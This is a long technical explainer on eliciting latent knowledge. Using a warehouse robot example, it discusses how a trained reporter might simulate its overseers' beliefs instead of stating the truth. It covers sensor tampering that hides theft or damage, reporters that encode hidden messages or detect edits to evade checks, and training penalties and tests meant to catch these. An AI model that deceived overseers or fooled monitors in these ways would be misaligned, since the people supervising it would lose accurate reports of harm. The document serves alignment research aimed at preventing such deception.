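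Engineers who look inside the model can confuse its representation of a fact with its representation of what a human believes about that fact. Christiano and colleagues warn that a neuron that seems to represent the diamond might instead represent "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its relationships with other neurons could reveal the difference. In the warehouse, a neuron that represents the supervisor's belief should change when a stack of crates blocks her view of a dented box, while a neuron that represents the dent should stay the same.

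### How an overseer in the scene affects each label source

The shortcut is most useful to a reporter when the world model predicts the same person who decides the labels.

| Label source | Is that person in the scene? | What the reporter could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | No, a written rule decides the label | Nothing about a person, though it can learn the gaps in the rule |
| Hindsight label | Only if the camera films the inspection | The forecast of what the clerk will find |
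| Human judgment of recordings | Usually not, but people on site may react in the same way | The forecast of their reaction |
| Human intervention | Often, and its effects are on record even if the person isn't | The forecast of the intervention |

Simulator labels are the least likely to teach a reporter to simulate its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI system trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. That advantage shrinks if operators continue training on real recordings or start from an image encoder already trained on pictures of people. Even then, the labels penalise a reporter that copies the supervisor's reaction when someone is crushed out of the supervisor's sight.

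Filming the inspection can help the world model learn to represent hidden damage, because it has to predict any broken jars the clerk unpacks on video. But the same video also trains it to predict which boxes she will reject and which damaged ones she will pass because she checks only the top layer. The operators could film the unpacked goods from above and keep her decision out of the frame, but they would still have no images of goods she never unpacks.

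Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In their worst case, an AI system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. Training on labels from such reports would reward a reporter for predicting the forged text.

When labellers judge recordings, it helps if they know things that the people on site don't. A labeller who receives the clerk's findings will often contradict the supervisor at the belt, and each time this happens, training penalises a reporter that copies the supervisor.

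Labels from interventions are the most affected when the world model also models its overseers. A takeover changes everything that follows, so a good world model of the whole drive has to predict it, and a reporter trained on takeover labels only needs to pass that prediction on. The prediction also changes what a direct translator should answer. In the invented test drives, 50 stretches would end in a collision if the driver did nothing, and the driver prevents 35 of these collisions. A world model that predicts the driver correctly therefore predicts 15 collisions, and a direct translator should flag only those 15 when asked "Will the car hit something?"

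An overseer who wants to know whether the plan itself is dangerous has to ask what would happen if nobody took over. The correct answer then covers all 50 stretches. To produce that answer, the world model must predict how the scene would continue without the driver's response, but the recordings contain few examples of drivers failing to respond to the dangers they notice best.

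## Can anything besides the labels favour the direct translator?

Sometimes the labels can't decide between the two reporters. If the warehouse operators train only on the 980 lifts without hidden crushes, the direct translator and the human simulator both have zero loss. Developers can then add a *regulariser*, a term that penalises some property of the reporter's parameters or computation:

$$L_{\text{total}}(r)=L(r)+\lambda R(r),$$

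where $L$ is the disagreement with the labels, $R$ the penalty and $\lambda$ its weight. Between two reporters that fit the labels equally well, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total, however small $\lambda$ is.

The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, matters once the labels contain errors. On the viewers' labels for all 1,000 lifts, the human simulator's loss is 0.02 lower than the direct translator's. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value in the sample code of Christiano and colleagues, the direct translator's penalty would have to be more than 0.2 lower than the human simulator's to offset this. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink the required difference, but it could also favour a reporter that has a low penalty but gets visible crushes wrong.

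### Small reporters and fast reporters

The simplest penalty is on complexity, for which Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the squared parameters, $R=\lVert\theta_r\rVert^2$. In their picture, a human simulator has to contain everything people assume about how the world works and a way to draw conclusions from it. A direct translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the world model's variables. Training a separate reporter for each question might increase the direct translator's advantage, because each translator would need only a few definitions.

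However, the translation can grow longer than a complete description of human reasoning, as in the Game of Life example. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a world model that represents a room as fields, from which a reporter must reconstruct atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies, before it can count the people. They admit this example isn't very realistic, but find it plausible that translating from existing neural networks is already complex.

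For a harm reporter, the problem may arise with a much smaller world model, because even a very small reporter can imitate viewers who look for dents. If the reporter has to answer only one question, the direct translator and the human simulator are both small.

Developers could instead penalise computation time, $R=T(r,q,z)$, the time reporter $r$ takes to answer question $q$ from latent state $z$. A human simulator has to reason through the human's model for each answer, while a direct translator can reuse results the world model has already computed. But if the world model has $10^{13}$ variables, even a quick operation on each one adds up for the translator. Simulating a human takes the same time however large the world model is, so the penalty could favour the simulator.

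This penalty would be more effective if the training questions forced a human simulator to do a lot of reasoning. Extremely hard problems, such as decrypting a message, don't help because both reporters may fail to solve them. Useful questions are slow to answer from the video but quick to answer from the latent state, and people must still be confident of the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could build such a dataset.

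### When the verdict is certain before the harm

A human simulator bases its answer on the predicted video, which the world model computes last. The next penalty therefore charges a reporter for reading variables that the world model computes late:

$$R=C(A_r)+T(r,q,z),$$

where $A_r$ is the set of internal values the reporter reads and $C(A_r)$ the computation needed to produce them. The time term is there because a reporter could otherwise read only the inputs and repeat the world model's work for free.

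Suppose a robber covers the vault's camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. A direct translator can answer as soon as the world model has computed the theft, but a human simulator has to wait for the rip, because it isn't clear until then that a viewer would find out.

The order can also be reversed. A more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show a diamond whatever happens, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the world model has computed the tampering, it can predict with certainty that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point avoids computing the rest.

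To see how training could favour this shortcut, suppose the world model computes each lift in 100 steps. Half of the training lifts crush the goods inside a cardboard box and leave a visible dent. The goods break at step 60, and the dent appears at step 80. The other half are harmless lifts of stiff crates that can't dent. For these, it is certain from step 20 that the viewers will say "no harm", but whether the goods survive becomes certain only at step 90.

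| Reporter | Steps for a crushed cardboard box | Steps for a harmless crate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Human simulator | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Reporter that stops when either the harm or the verdict is certain | 60 | 20 | 40 |

All three reporters match every training label, and the last one needs the fewest steps. In use, it will report "no harm" at step 20 for a crate whose contents break at step 90. The operators could remove the crates from the training set, but then they would be using the reporter on crates without having trained it on any.

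The shortcut reporter acts as a direct translator for cardboard boxes, and Christiano and colleagues hope that developers could use this. If the best-scoring reporter consists of a direct translator and some shortcuts, developers might use imitative generalization to learn the parts in a form people can use, then answer real questions with the translator alone. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough to force reporters into this structure.

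### Reporters that work with too many world models

A translation depends on the details of one particular world model. For example, a reporter might locate a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense in a world model that used those variables for something else. A human simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any world model that represents the video in the same way. Developers could therefore use the penalty

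$$R=\log_2 M(r),$$

where $M(r)$ is the number of world models with which the reporter gives plausible-looking answers. Since nobody can count these, the practical version searches for the simplest world model that works with the reporter and charges for how much simpler it is than the real one.

Christiano's invented sizes, 1,000 bits for the human simulator and 10,000 for the direct translator, show when this can succeed. Suppose the world model takes $N$ bits to describe, and the requirement to work with the direct translator already determines $s$ of those bits. The human simulator works with all the alternatives. If developers charge for the reporter's own size as well, the totals are

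$$\text{human simulator: } 1{,}000+N,\qquad \text{direct translator: } 10{,}000+N-s.$$

The direct translator wins if $s$ is greater than 9,000. A human simulator could reduce its compatibility penalty to zero by storing a description of the real world model and giving nonsense answers when used with any other model. That description takes $N$ bits, so the simulator's total would stay the same.

Because $s$ can't exceed $N$, the penalty can't favour the direct translator if the world model's description is shorter than 9,000 bits. A simulation of atoms could have a description that short, since all atoms follow the same laws, and still contain so many variables that translating from it is long and slow. Christiano and colleagues use this case against the penalty. They find the penalty promising where the world model is much more complex than the reporter, which they think is typical.

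### Comparing answers across situations

A single false answer can look reasonable on its own but suspicious beside others. If the vault's owner sees two nearly identical scenes and the reporter mentions tampering only where the tampering is visible, it is probably a human simulator. The corresponding penalty is

$$R=I\big(X,\hat p_r(X)\big),$$

where $\hat p_r(X)$ is the distribution of the reporter's answers about $X$ over many situations, and $I$ is a human's rating of how implausible that distribution is.

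Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber normally gets the diamond. Before looking at the actions in detail, the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the vault will stop the robber and a 1% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The owner can see these accesses but doesn't know that they raise the chance of tampering to 49%.

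With these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A human simulator applies the owner's reasoning, which treats tampering and successful protection as equally good explanations for this. It therefore reports each in about 25% of cases but almost never both, whereas independent reports would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, with no such negative correlation. The owner can penalise the correlation without understanding what the memory accesses do.

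A reporter could avoid this penalty by simulating a human, looking for correlations that a check would catch, and adjusting its answers to remove them. To adjust them correctly, it has to find out where the owner's model is wrong. Running the full world model many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the owner's might reveal the same errors. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is "very far from watertight" and that some consistency check may still give the direct translator a large advantage. But they suspect that for every set of checks, some consistent false story would pass, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth.

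*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also relies on consistency. Its system names hidden causes in ordinary language, gives them probabilities, and distinguishes questions about a fact from questions about what somebody would say. The paper argues that an explanation that merely sounds plausible must violate the consistency constraints among these probabilities, so training penalises it. The argument covers knowledge that the model can put into words. The constraints would rule out a reason that doesn't support its conclusion, but a false story whose parts support one another is harder to exclude.

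Christiano and colleagues were most interested in an approach based on *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. If a diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it is usually still there after 11. A direct translator's answers might reflect this because the world model strongly connects the variables for the two moments. A human simulator's answers reflect it because the simulator searches for a story that fits human expectations. Developers could prefer the reporter with the simpler explanation for its consistency, but when Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody had precisely defined such an explanation.

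### What 197 proposals added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault report, invited outsiders to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples known at the time. The judges then described new counterexamples to the winning families of proposals, so a prize doesn't mean that a proposal works.

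The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI system. For example, an auxiliary model $h$ might try to reconstruct the world model's latent state from the reporter's answers to $m$ questions, with the penalty

$$R=\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z-h\big(r(q_1,z),\dots,r(q_m,z)\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

True answers carry information about the latent state that the video doesn't show, but a reporter could also convey this information in code. Allowing only "yes" and "no" stops it from hiding messages in its wording, but twenty such answers about the insides of closed boxes can still distinguish about a million latent states, whether or not the answers are true. Requiring consistent answers makes a code harder to compute, though the reporter can usually still use some facts that observation leaves open. Rewarding usefulness to a human fails even without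 a code, because a human simulator describes a world that works as people expect, so people can easily predict the video from its answers.

Another prize went to the idea that answers should change only gradually. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the tenth attempt takes about 2 milliseconds and falls between two camera frames. The theft hardly differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise large differences between the answers for similar latent states $z$ and $z'$:

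$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|r(z)-r(z')|}{\lVert z-z'\rVert}\right].$$

However, similar latent states can describe very different situations. If a world model stored its conclusions as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the latent state but would reverse its meaning. The true answer can also change abruptly with a small change in force. If a jar breaks at 40 newtons, a direct translator has to change its answer about breakage between 39 and 41. The penalty is therefore better suited to questions about force or position than to a yes-or-no question about harm.

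Several entrants limited how much of the world model the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it can again stop once the human's verdict is certain. Giving the reporter a fixed set of variables fails if the world model stores the same fact in different places at different times. A random selection doesn't help if a human simulator needs far fewer variables than a direct translator, because the simulator could then work with nearly every selection large enough for the translator.

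A related proposal compresses the latent state so that it still supports answers to many questions but no longer allows another model to reconstruct the video. However, the compressor could simulate a human and store only the simulated human's conclusions. For a single harm question, one bit recording "the viewer will say no harm" meets both requirements. With many questions, finding such a code may take too much computation, and the Alignment Research Center expects the best compressor in practice to mix translation with human simulation.

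A prize-winning proposal on causal interventions tests the reporter by changing the world model's state. Developers look for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the reporter give a different answer $a$,

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_0\quad\text{such that}\quad r(q,z+\delta)=a,$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ counts the altered values. They then rerun the later computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers make sense. If the change turns "the jars are intact" into "the jars are broken", the reporter should also predict that the clerk will find glass. But a bad reporter could watch one particular spot in the latent state for signs of editing. If it finds any, it reads the edit as a coded instruction and answers as a human would who imagined broken jars. Writing that code may be a smaller change than altering everything connected with real breakage.

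Some entrants proposed keeping the reporter honest by starting with a world model simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, then penalising how much the reporter changes each time the world model is upgraded. This works only if the world model changes gradually enough. If an upgrade adds an entirely different way of predicting, the reporter needs a new translation for it, and switching to human simulation for that part may be a smaller change than learning the translation.

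### Mind-blindness and a borrowed human mind

One entry with an honourable mention proposed giving the reporter "mind-blindness", so that its internal activity reveals nothing about how people think. Developers would train a separate model to predict how people explain their answers. A detector $D$ would then try to reconstruct that model's activity $s(z)$ from the reporter's activity $h_r(z)$, and training would penalise the reporter if the detector succeeded:

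$$R=-\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(z)-D(h_r(z))\rVert^2.$$

Some proposals rest on the hope that a reporter can easily give a false answer but can't easily simulate human reasoning on real inputs without leaving a trace. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could scramble its simulation so thoroughly that recovering it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. If direct translation is hard enough, simulating human reasoning and scrambling the simulation is still easier.

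The penalty can also affect an honest reporter. When a crush is visible, the damage to the goods largely determines what a viewer will think, so a direct translator's activity helps the detector too. Developers could reduce this by having the detector look for something less closely tied to the facts, such as the viewer's confidence.

A different proposal makes the predictor do some of its thinking inside an imitated human mind. For a prediction that takes 90 steps, the predictor might reason for 30 steps and encode its conclusions as beliefs in the imitated mind. That mind reasons for the next 30 steps, and the predictor then decodes the result and finishes in the last 30. To answer a question, the predictor encodes its final state in the same way and reads off what the imitated human now believes.

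An honest translation would let the human model do useful work, whereas the AI would gain nothing from those 30 steps if the encoder only simulated what a viewer would conclude. Developers could vary the handover times at random so that the encoder can't use one translation for reasoning and another for reporting.

Unfortunately, the encoder could use the human model's computation dishonestly. It could describe an imaginary room with a computer whose output matters, so that the human model would work out a calculation the AI needs. It could also supply footage from imaginary extra cameras, which would be informative in ordinary scenes, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could produce a scene that would fool the imaginary cameras too.

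### Outside the impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result, Theorem 5.2, covers only training strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Two reporters that give identical answers in training may differ in size or in what they read, so a penalty on a reporter's internals can favour one over the other, in which case the theorem does not apply.

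That alone doesn't make training favour honesty. With Christiano's sizes of 1,000 and 10,000 bits, a complexity penalty isn't indifferent either, but it selects the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues' example of a non-indifferent strategy is to keep training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability, which has no particular connection with honesty. To get a direct translator, developers need evidence that their penalty is lower for it than for every dishonest reporter that fits the labels.

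Friedl and colleagues offer no such penalty, but they suggest that interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, could provide feedback during training. They leave this to future experiments. Such feedback would depend on more than the model's answers, but developers would still need to know that it rewards truthful reports rather than internals that only look truthful to the people or tools examining them.

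### Worst cases and ordinary training

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating from the world model. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how often this is true, because they want a method that works even in the worst case. This standard lets them examine many ideas on paper before models are capable enough to show the problem. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

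Operators who must choose a training method now can use penalties that fail in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues would train reporters with several combinations of penalties if they were given a powerful AI system at short notice. They would use the penalty on late variables and a combination of size, speed and compatibility with other world models. They would also look for training cases that require a lot of computation from a bad reporter and little from an honest one, and ask highly skilled people to devise consistency checks.

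Experiments on language models give some idea of how restricted reporters behave. A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, and one that reads the middle layers can't use values computed later. Such probes mostly reported the truth in Mallen and colleagues' experiments. But simplicity wasn't enough in Roger and colleagues' altered tampering stories, where one probe apparently learned to predict the auditor's findings. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adding a penalty.

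*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a related idea from the prize, in which a model learns from increasingly careful evaluators and then extrapolates to a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center had objected that the model might learn to imitate a fallible evaluator who is better than any in training. Labelling each example with its evaluator's quality makes it harder for the model to fit the data by imitating one such evaluator. But the model may then learn how the training data depend on the label, and behave unpredictably when given a label that no real evaluator could have produced. The method's mixed results on arithmetic are only indirect evidence about regularisers, because it changes the model's input and doesn't penalise its internals.

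The warehouse operators could test the assumption behind the counterexamples in their simulator. They would train reporters of increasing size, some on the true labels and others on the viewers' labels, and record how large a reporter must be to identify hidden crushes and how large it must be to reproduce the viewers' verdicts. If identifying hidden crushes takes a much larger reporter, a size penalty will probably favour the human simulator. If both tasks take about the same size, the operators would have to look for another difference, such as how early in the world model's computation each answer becomes available.

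## How can label sources be combined, and the reporter tested?

Each of the four label sources records the result of a particular process, and each process misses different harms.

| Label source | What the label records | Harm it misses | Simulator it rewards | Main cost | Does it exist for actions never taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Whether exact simulated quantities break a written rule | Damage that the rule or the simulated physics leaves out | One that predicts the rule's output | Building a realistic simulator | Yes, if someone simulates them |
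| Hindsight label | What a measurement or inspection found | Damage that the inspection doesn't cover or that appears later | One that predicts the inspector's findings | Inspections, and the harm itself | No |
| Human judgment | What a viewer concluded from a recording | Damage that isn't visible | One that predicts the viewer's verdict | Viewers' time | Only if people rate predicted videos |
| Human intervention | When a person expected harm | Dangers that the person didn't notice in time | One that predicts the person's reaction | Constant supervision | No, and stopping an action also hides its outcome |

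The gaps only partly overlap, so a combination can catch harms that any single source would miss.

### Treating every label as evidence

Suppose labels from a viewer, a microphone and a clerk conflict for the same box. A majority vote would count them equally, although a clerk who finds broken glass is rarely wrong. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weigh such answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true answers from recorded ones, and researchers have used their model to combine annotators' labels ever since.

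The model treats the true condition $y$ of the goods as unobserved. Each source $m$ has a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities $h_m(k\mid c)$ that it gives label $k$ when the truth is $c$. If $\pi_c$ is the overall share of boxes in condition $c$, then after the labels $k_1,\dots,k_M$,

$$\Pr(y=c\mid k_1,\dots,k_M)\ \propto\ \pi_c\prod_{m=1}^{M}h_m(k_m\mid c).$$

Suppose 10% of lifts crush goods, and the three sources have these invented rates:

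| Source | Reports harm when goods are crushed | Reports harm when goods are unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | 80% | 2% |
| Microphone | 70% | 10% |
| Clerk | 95% | 0.1% |

For one box, only the clerk reports harm. The product for "harm" is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0057, and for "no harm" it is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0008. The probability of harm is therefore 0.0057 / (0.0057 + 0.0008), or about 88%. A majority vote would have passed the box. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends the model over majority voting when annotators have different error patterns.

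Operators rarely know the error rates in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimated them from the labels, without needing any true labels. Their algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between computing the probability of harm for each box from the current rates and using those probabilities to re-estimate how often each source is right. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out that when they proposed the algorithm, nobody knew under what conditions the labels determine the error rates. Later researchers found such conditions, for example by analysing the answers of three annotators at a time.

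Those conditions don't help with a shared blind spot. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that a box's true label is the only thing about it that affects a source's response, so it treats a visible crush and a hidden one alike. In the warehouse, 5 of the 100 crushes are in the bottom layer, where the clerk doesn't look. Suppose they also make no sound and leave the box intact. Among the boxes that all three sources pass, the model predicts 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.3 crushes, but there are 5. Estimating the rates again doesn't reveal the mistake. The labels would be the same if those five boxes held unharmed goods, so the algorithm counts them as harmless and estimates that the clerk misses almost no crushes.

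Adding more viewers of the same recording can make the estimate worse. If the clerk reports harm and one viewer reports no harm, the rates in the table give a 96% probability of a crush. That probability drops to 47% with three viewers who report no harm, and to 4% with five. The model treats each viewer's report as independent evidence, although they all saw the same intact box. Operators should treat all viewers of one recording as a single source.

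An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. It gives labeller $m$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$ of labelling item $i$ correctly, where $\alpha_m$ is the labeller's ability and a high $\beta_i$ marks an easy item. GLAD can model a blurred recording, where viewers guess, with a $\beta_i$ near zero. But when a crush is hidden from view, viewers all confidently give the same wrong answer, so their labels match those for an easy, harmless box.

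The combined estimate is still a label source, so a reporter trained on it can learn to predict the estimate, including the mistakes that all its sources share.

### Explaining what people wrote

A confusion matrix records how often a viewer is wrong but not why. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain human statements by their likely causes instead of imitating them. It would have no goals of its own, and would form theories about its data and use them to answer questions. It would prefer compact theories that predict the data well, which the researchers expect to take the form of causal explanations that people can read.

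In a talk later that year, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained how the training data would separate facts from claims. A proven theorem enters the data as a fact, but a tweet enters only as "someone wrote X". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* adds that whenever someone asserts X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible cause of the assertion, which lets users ask about X itself.

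In the warehouse, a viewer's verdict would enter the data as "the viewer wrote that this lift did no harm". If the grip record implies a 60% chance that goods inside a rigid crate were crushed, the verdict leaves the probability at 60%, because the viewer would write the same thing either way. If the goods were in a thin box that always buckles when they break, the same verdict would nearly rule out a crush. Using a single error rate for the viewer would give the verdict the same weight in both cases.

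The system would also screen its own output by estimating how much an answer or action raises the risk of harm. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work but a 30% chance that revealing this number would lead to harm, so it returns no prediction.

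Bengio argues that with enough data and computation, such a system may answer "unknown" when it could have known better, but it won't be confidently wrong. He doesn't claim that it would reveal everything it knows. For uncertain events, users can ask about a range, such as whether the probability of a crush is between 10% and 15%. An overseer who refuses every plan with an "unknown" risk would avoid a hidden crush that the system fails to report, but would get more false alarms. A human simulator is more dangerous because it confidently answers "no harm" in that case.

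This argument depends on what enters the data as fact. If operators record the clerk's inspections as "the goods are intact", five of those facts are false, and even a perfect inference from them will miss damage in the bottom layer. They should record "the clerk found no damage in the top layer" instead. The safety theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has the same limit, because it measures safety relative to the ideal inference from the data, not relative to the world. The theorem states that

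$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\ \leq\ C\,R,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and $C$ is how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk and nothing in training rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. They exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that breaks a jar after one missed warning.

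A reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected on the forum LessWrong that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model could act like persistent goals. If its assumptions hold, the theorem bounds how often such errors could combine into serious harm, which partly answers the objection.

The more pressing objection for a harm reporter is that "the goods are crushed" could come to mean "a careful inspector would report crushed goods". Both readings fit every case that an inspector gets right. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to Scientist AI, so correct facts in training don't guarantee the intended reading. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain what many different people write, which should favour the factual reading, but they present this as a premise that needs testing. In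 an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that training aims for a predictor that fits the data and has a short description. A human simulator can have a shorter description than a direct translator, so this aim alone doesn't guarantee the factual reading. He also said in his talk that he can't completely rule out a drift in meaning, and suggested checking the system's use of words against an ordinary language model's. This check could detect strange usage, but an ordinary language model also lacks information about what is inside a closed box.

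*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. This is normally true of a robot's world model, whose latent state consists of numbers that somebody would have to translate into statements before the method could use them. The proposal also sets requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and none of the three papers on LawZero's research page reports a trained Predictor.

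### Heeding any reporter that warns

Operators who can't decide which labels or penalties to trust can train several reporters. The first practical recommendation of Christiano and colleagues was to train many reporters on the same world model and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is most likely acting like a human simulator. If one reporter reports a problem a human wouldn't have noticed, its answer probably comes from the latent state, so the overseer should take the report seriously even if the other reporters disagree.

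If $n$ reporters make independent errors, each missing a hidden crush with probability $m$ and raising a false alarm with probability $f$, then

$$\Pr(\text{all miss})=m^n,\qquad \Pr(\text{at least one false alarm})=1-(1-f)^n.$$

The table uses $m=40\%$ and $f=2\%$ for the 20 hidden crushes and 900 harmless lifts in the warehouse. In the last row, all the reporters miss the five crushes in the bottom layer, and each independently misses 3 of the other 15.

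| Rule for stopping a lift | Hidden crushes missed | Harmless lifts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reporter warns | 8 | 18 |
| At least three of five warn | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Any of five warns | 0.2 | 86 |
| Any of five warns, with a shared blind spot | 5 | 86 |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms but leaves most of the missed crushes. Rejecting a plan if any reporter gives a warning does the reverse, which suits a planner that can choose another plan. But this calculation assumes that the reporters err independently, and it is much too optimistic if they all miss the same harms. A planner that searches for plans without warnings may then tend to select plans that cause those harms.

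The choice of training data is therefore at least as important as the number of reporters. Christiano and colleagues suggest using labels from people who are likely to make different mistakes, and a small set of very careful labels. They would also vary the penalties, network designs and training algorithms. Some reporters should learn from data that the world model has never received, so that the model can't predict with certainty what the evaluators can detect. In the warehouse, one reporter could learn from simulated forces, another from opened boxes and a third from viewers. If the operators merged all these labels before training, an error in the merged labels could affect every reporter.

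The rule fails if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing, because a warning is then no longer evidence that a reporter has found something. Christiano and colleagues also think the whole approach will almost certainly fail for sufficiently large models that search for solutions or train other models internally.

The paper describes two ways to clean the data before training. An AI critic could point out how a viewer might be wrong, for instance because a crate is too stiff to dent even when its contents are crushed. If the viewer then declines to judge, the hidden crush gets no label instead of a wrong one, and training doesn't penalise the direct translator for reporting it. Developers could also compute which few training examples most influence a reporter's answers in confusing cases, then relabel or discard them.

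### Testing with harm that the overseer can't see

When no reporter warns, the plan may be harmless or the reporters may share a blind spot. To distinguish the two, operators need cases of harm that the training labels would miss and that they know about from another source. A suitable test has four steps:

1. The operators choose a source of truth that plays no part in training, such as pressure sensors inside test boxes. It has to detect damage that the training labels miss.
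2. They produce pairs of lifts that look identical to viewers, one that crushes the goods and one that doesn't.
3. They train a separate classifier on sensor labels from other pairs, to check whether the latent state contains the difference at all.
4. They compare each of the reporter's answers with the truth and, separately, with the overseer's verdict.

The observations in a pair have to be identical for the overseer but not for the world model. The world model might receive a touch reading, or a sequence of grip commands that viewers can't interpret. If all its inputs were the same for both lifts, no reporter could distinguish them, and the test would provide no information about the labels.

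On such pairs, the viewers always conclude "no harm". If a quarter of the crushes are in the bottom layer, the expected scores are:

| Reporter | Agreement with the truth | Agreement with the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 50% |
| Human simulator | 50% | 100% |
| Simulator of the top-layer inspection | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Reporter that always warns | 50% | 0% |

The direct translator's perfect score depends on the world model predicting every lift correctly. The human simulator and the reporter that always warns get the same score for truth, so only the comparison with the overseer distinguishes them. Operators can add pairs with the opposite mismatch, in which a box was already dented but the goods are fine. A reporter that has only learned to distrust intact boxes would score badly on these pairs.

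The test can reveal only the errors that its source of truth can detect. Roger and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving successful tampering out of their trusted training data. Labeling it would require an extra measurement, which a system might also learn to fool. Examples that people can still understand might be too hard to build. Both problems apply to a test as well. Operators can detect a crushed jar with a pressure sensor, but they have no comparable instrument for a plan that no human understands.

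An easier version treats people's judgments as the truth. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention training reporters on weaker data and evaluating them against "held out overseers". The warehouse operators could train the reporter on labels from people who watch blurred video, then test it against the judgments of people who watch sharp video. If the reporter detects cracks that only the second group can see, it has learned more than the first group's verdicts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reporter would also detect cracks that the second group misses.

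### What 60 correct warnings prove

Suppose the reporter warns about all 60 hidden crushes in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%.$$

For larger tests without a miss, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

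| Independent cases, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One miss among the 60 cases would raise the limit to about 7.7%, and the operators would need 93 cases with only one miss to bring it back to 5%.

The cases must be independent. If the operators stage six kinds of accident and repeat each ten times with almost no variation, the reporter may give the same answer to all ten repeats of a kind. The test then provides little more evidence than six cases would, and the limit is closer to 39% than to 5%.

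The limit also applies only to the kinds of harm in the sample, so a test on crushed jars, however many, puts no limit on the miss rate for leaking bottles. Similarly, a reporter that simulates the top-layer inspection would catch all 60 crushes in a test drawn from the top layer and still miss every crush further down. If the test instead had 45 cases from the top layer and 15 from the bottom, a perfect result would limit the miss rate to 6.4% for the top layer and 18% for the bottom.

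Sampling real accidents avoids guessing which kinds matter, but it is slow. In the warehouse, 20 of the 920 intact-looking boxes contain crushed goods, so the clerk would have to empty about 2,760 such boxes to find 60 cases. Staging crushes is much quicker, though staged crushes may differ from accidental ones. A sensible compromise is to stage most cases and use a smaller random sample of real lifts to look for kinds of damage that nobody thought to stage. That sample should come from plans the planner selected, because the planner may tend to select plans whose harm the reporter underestimates.

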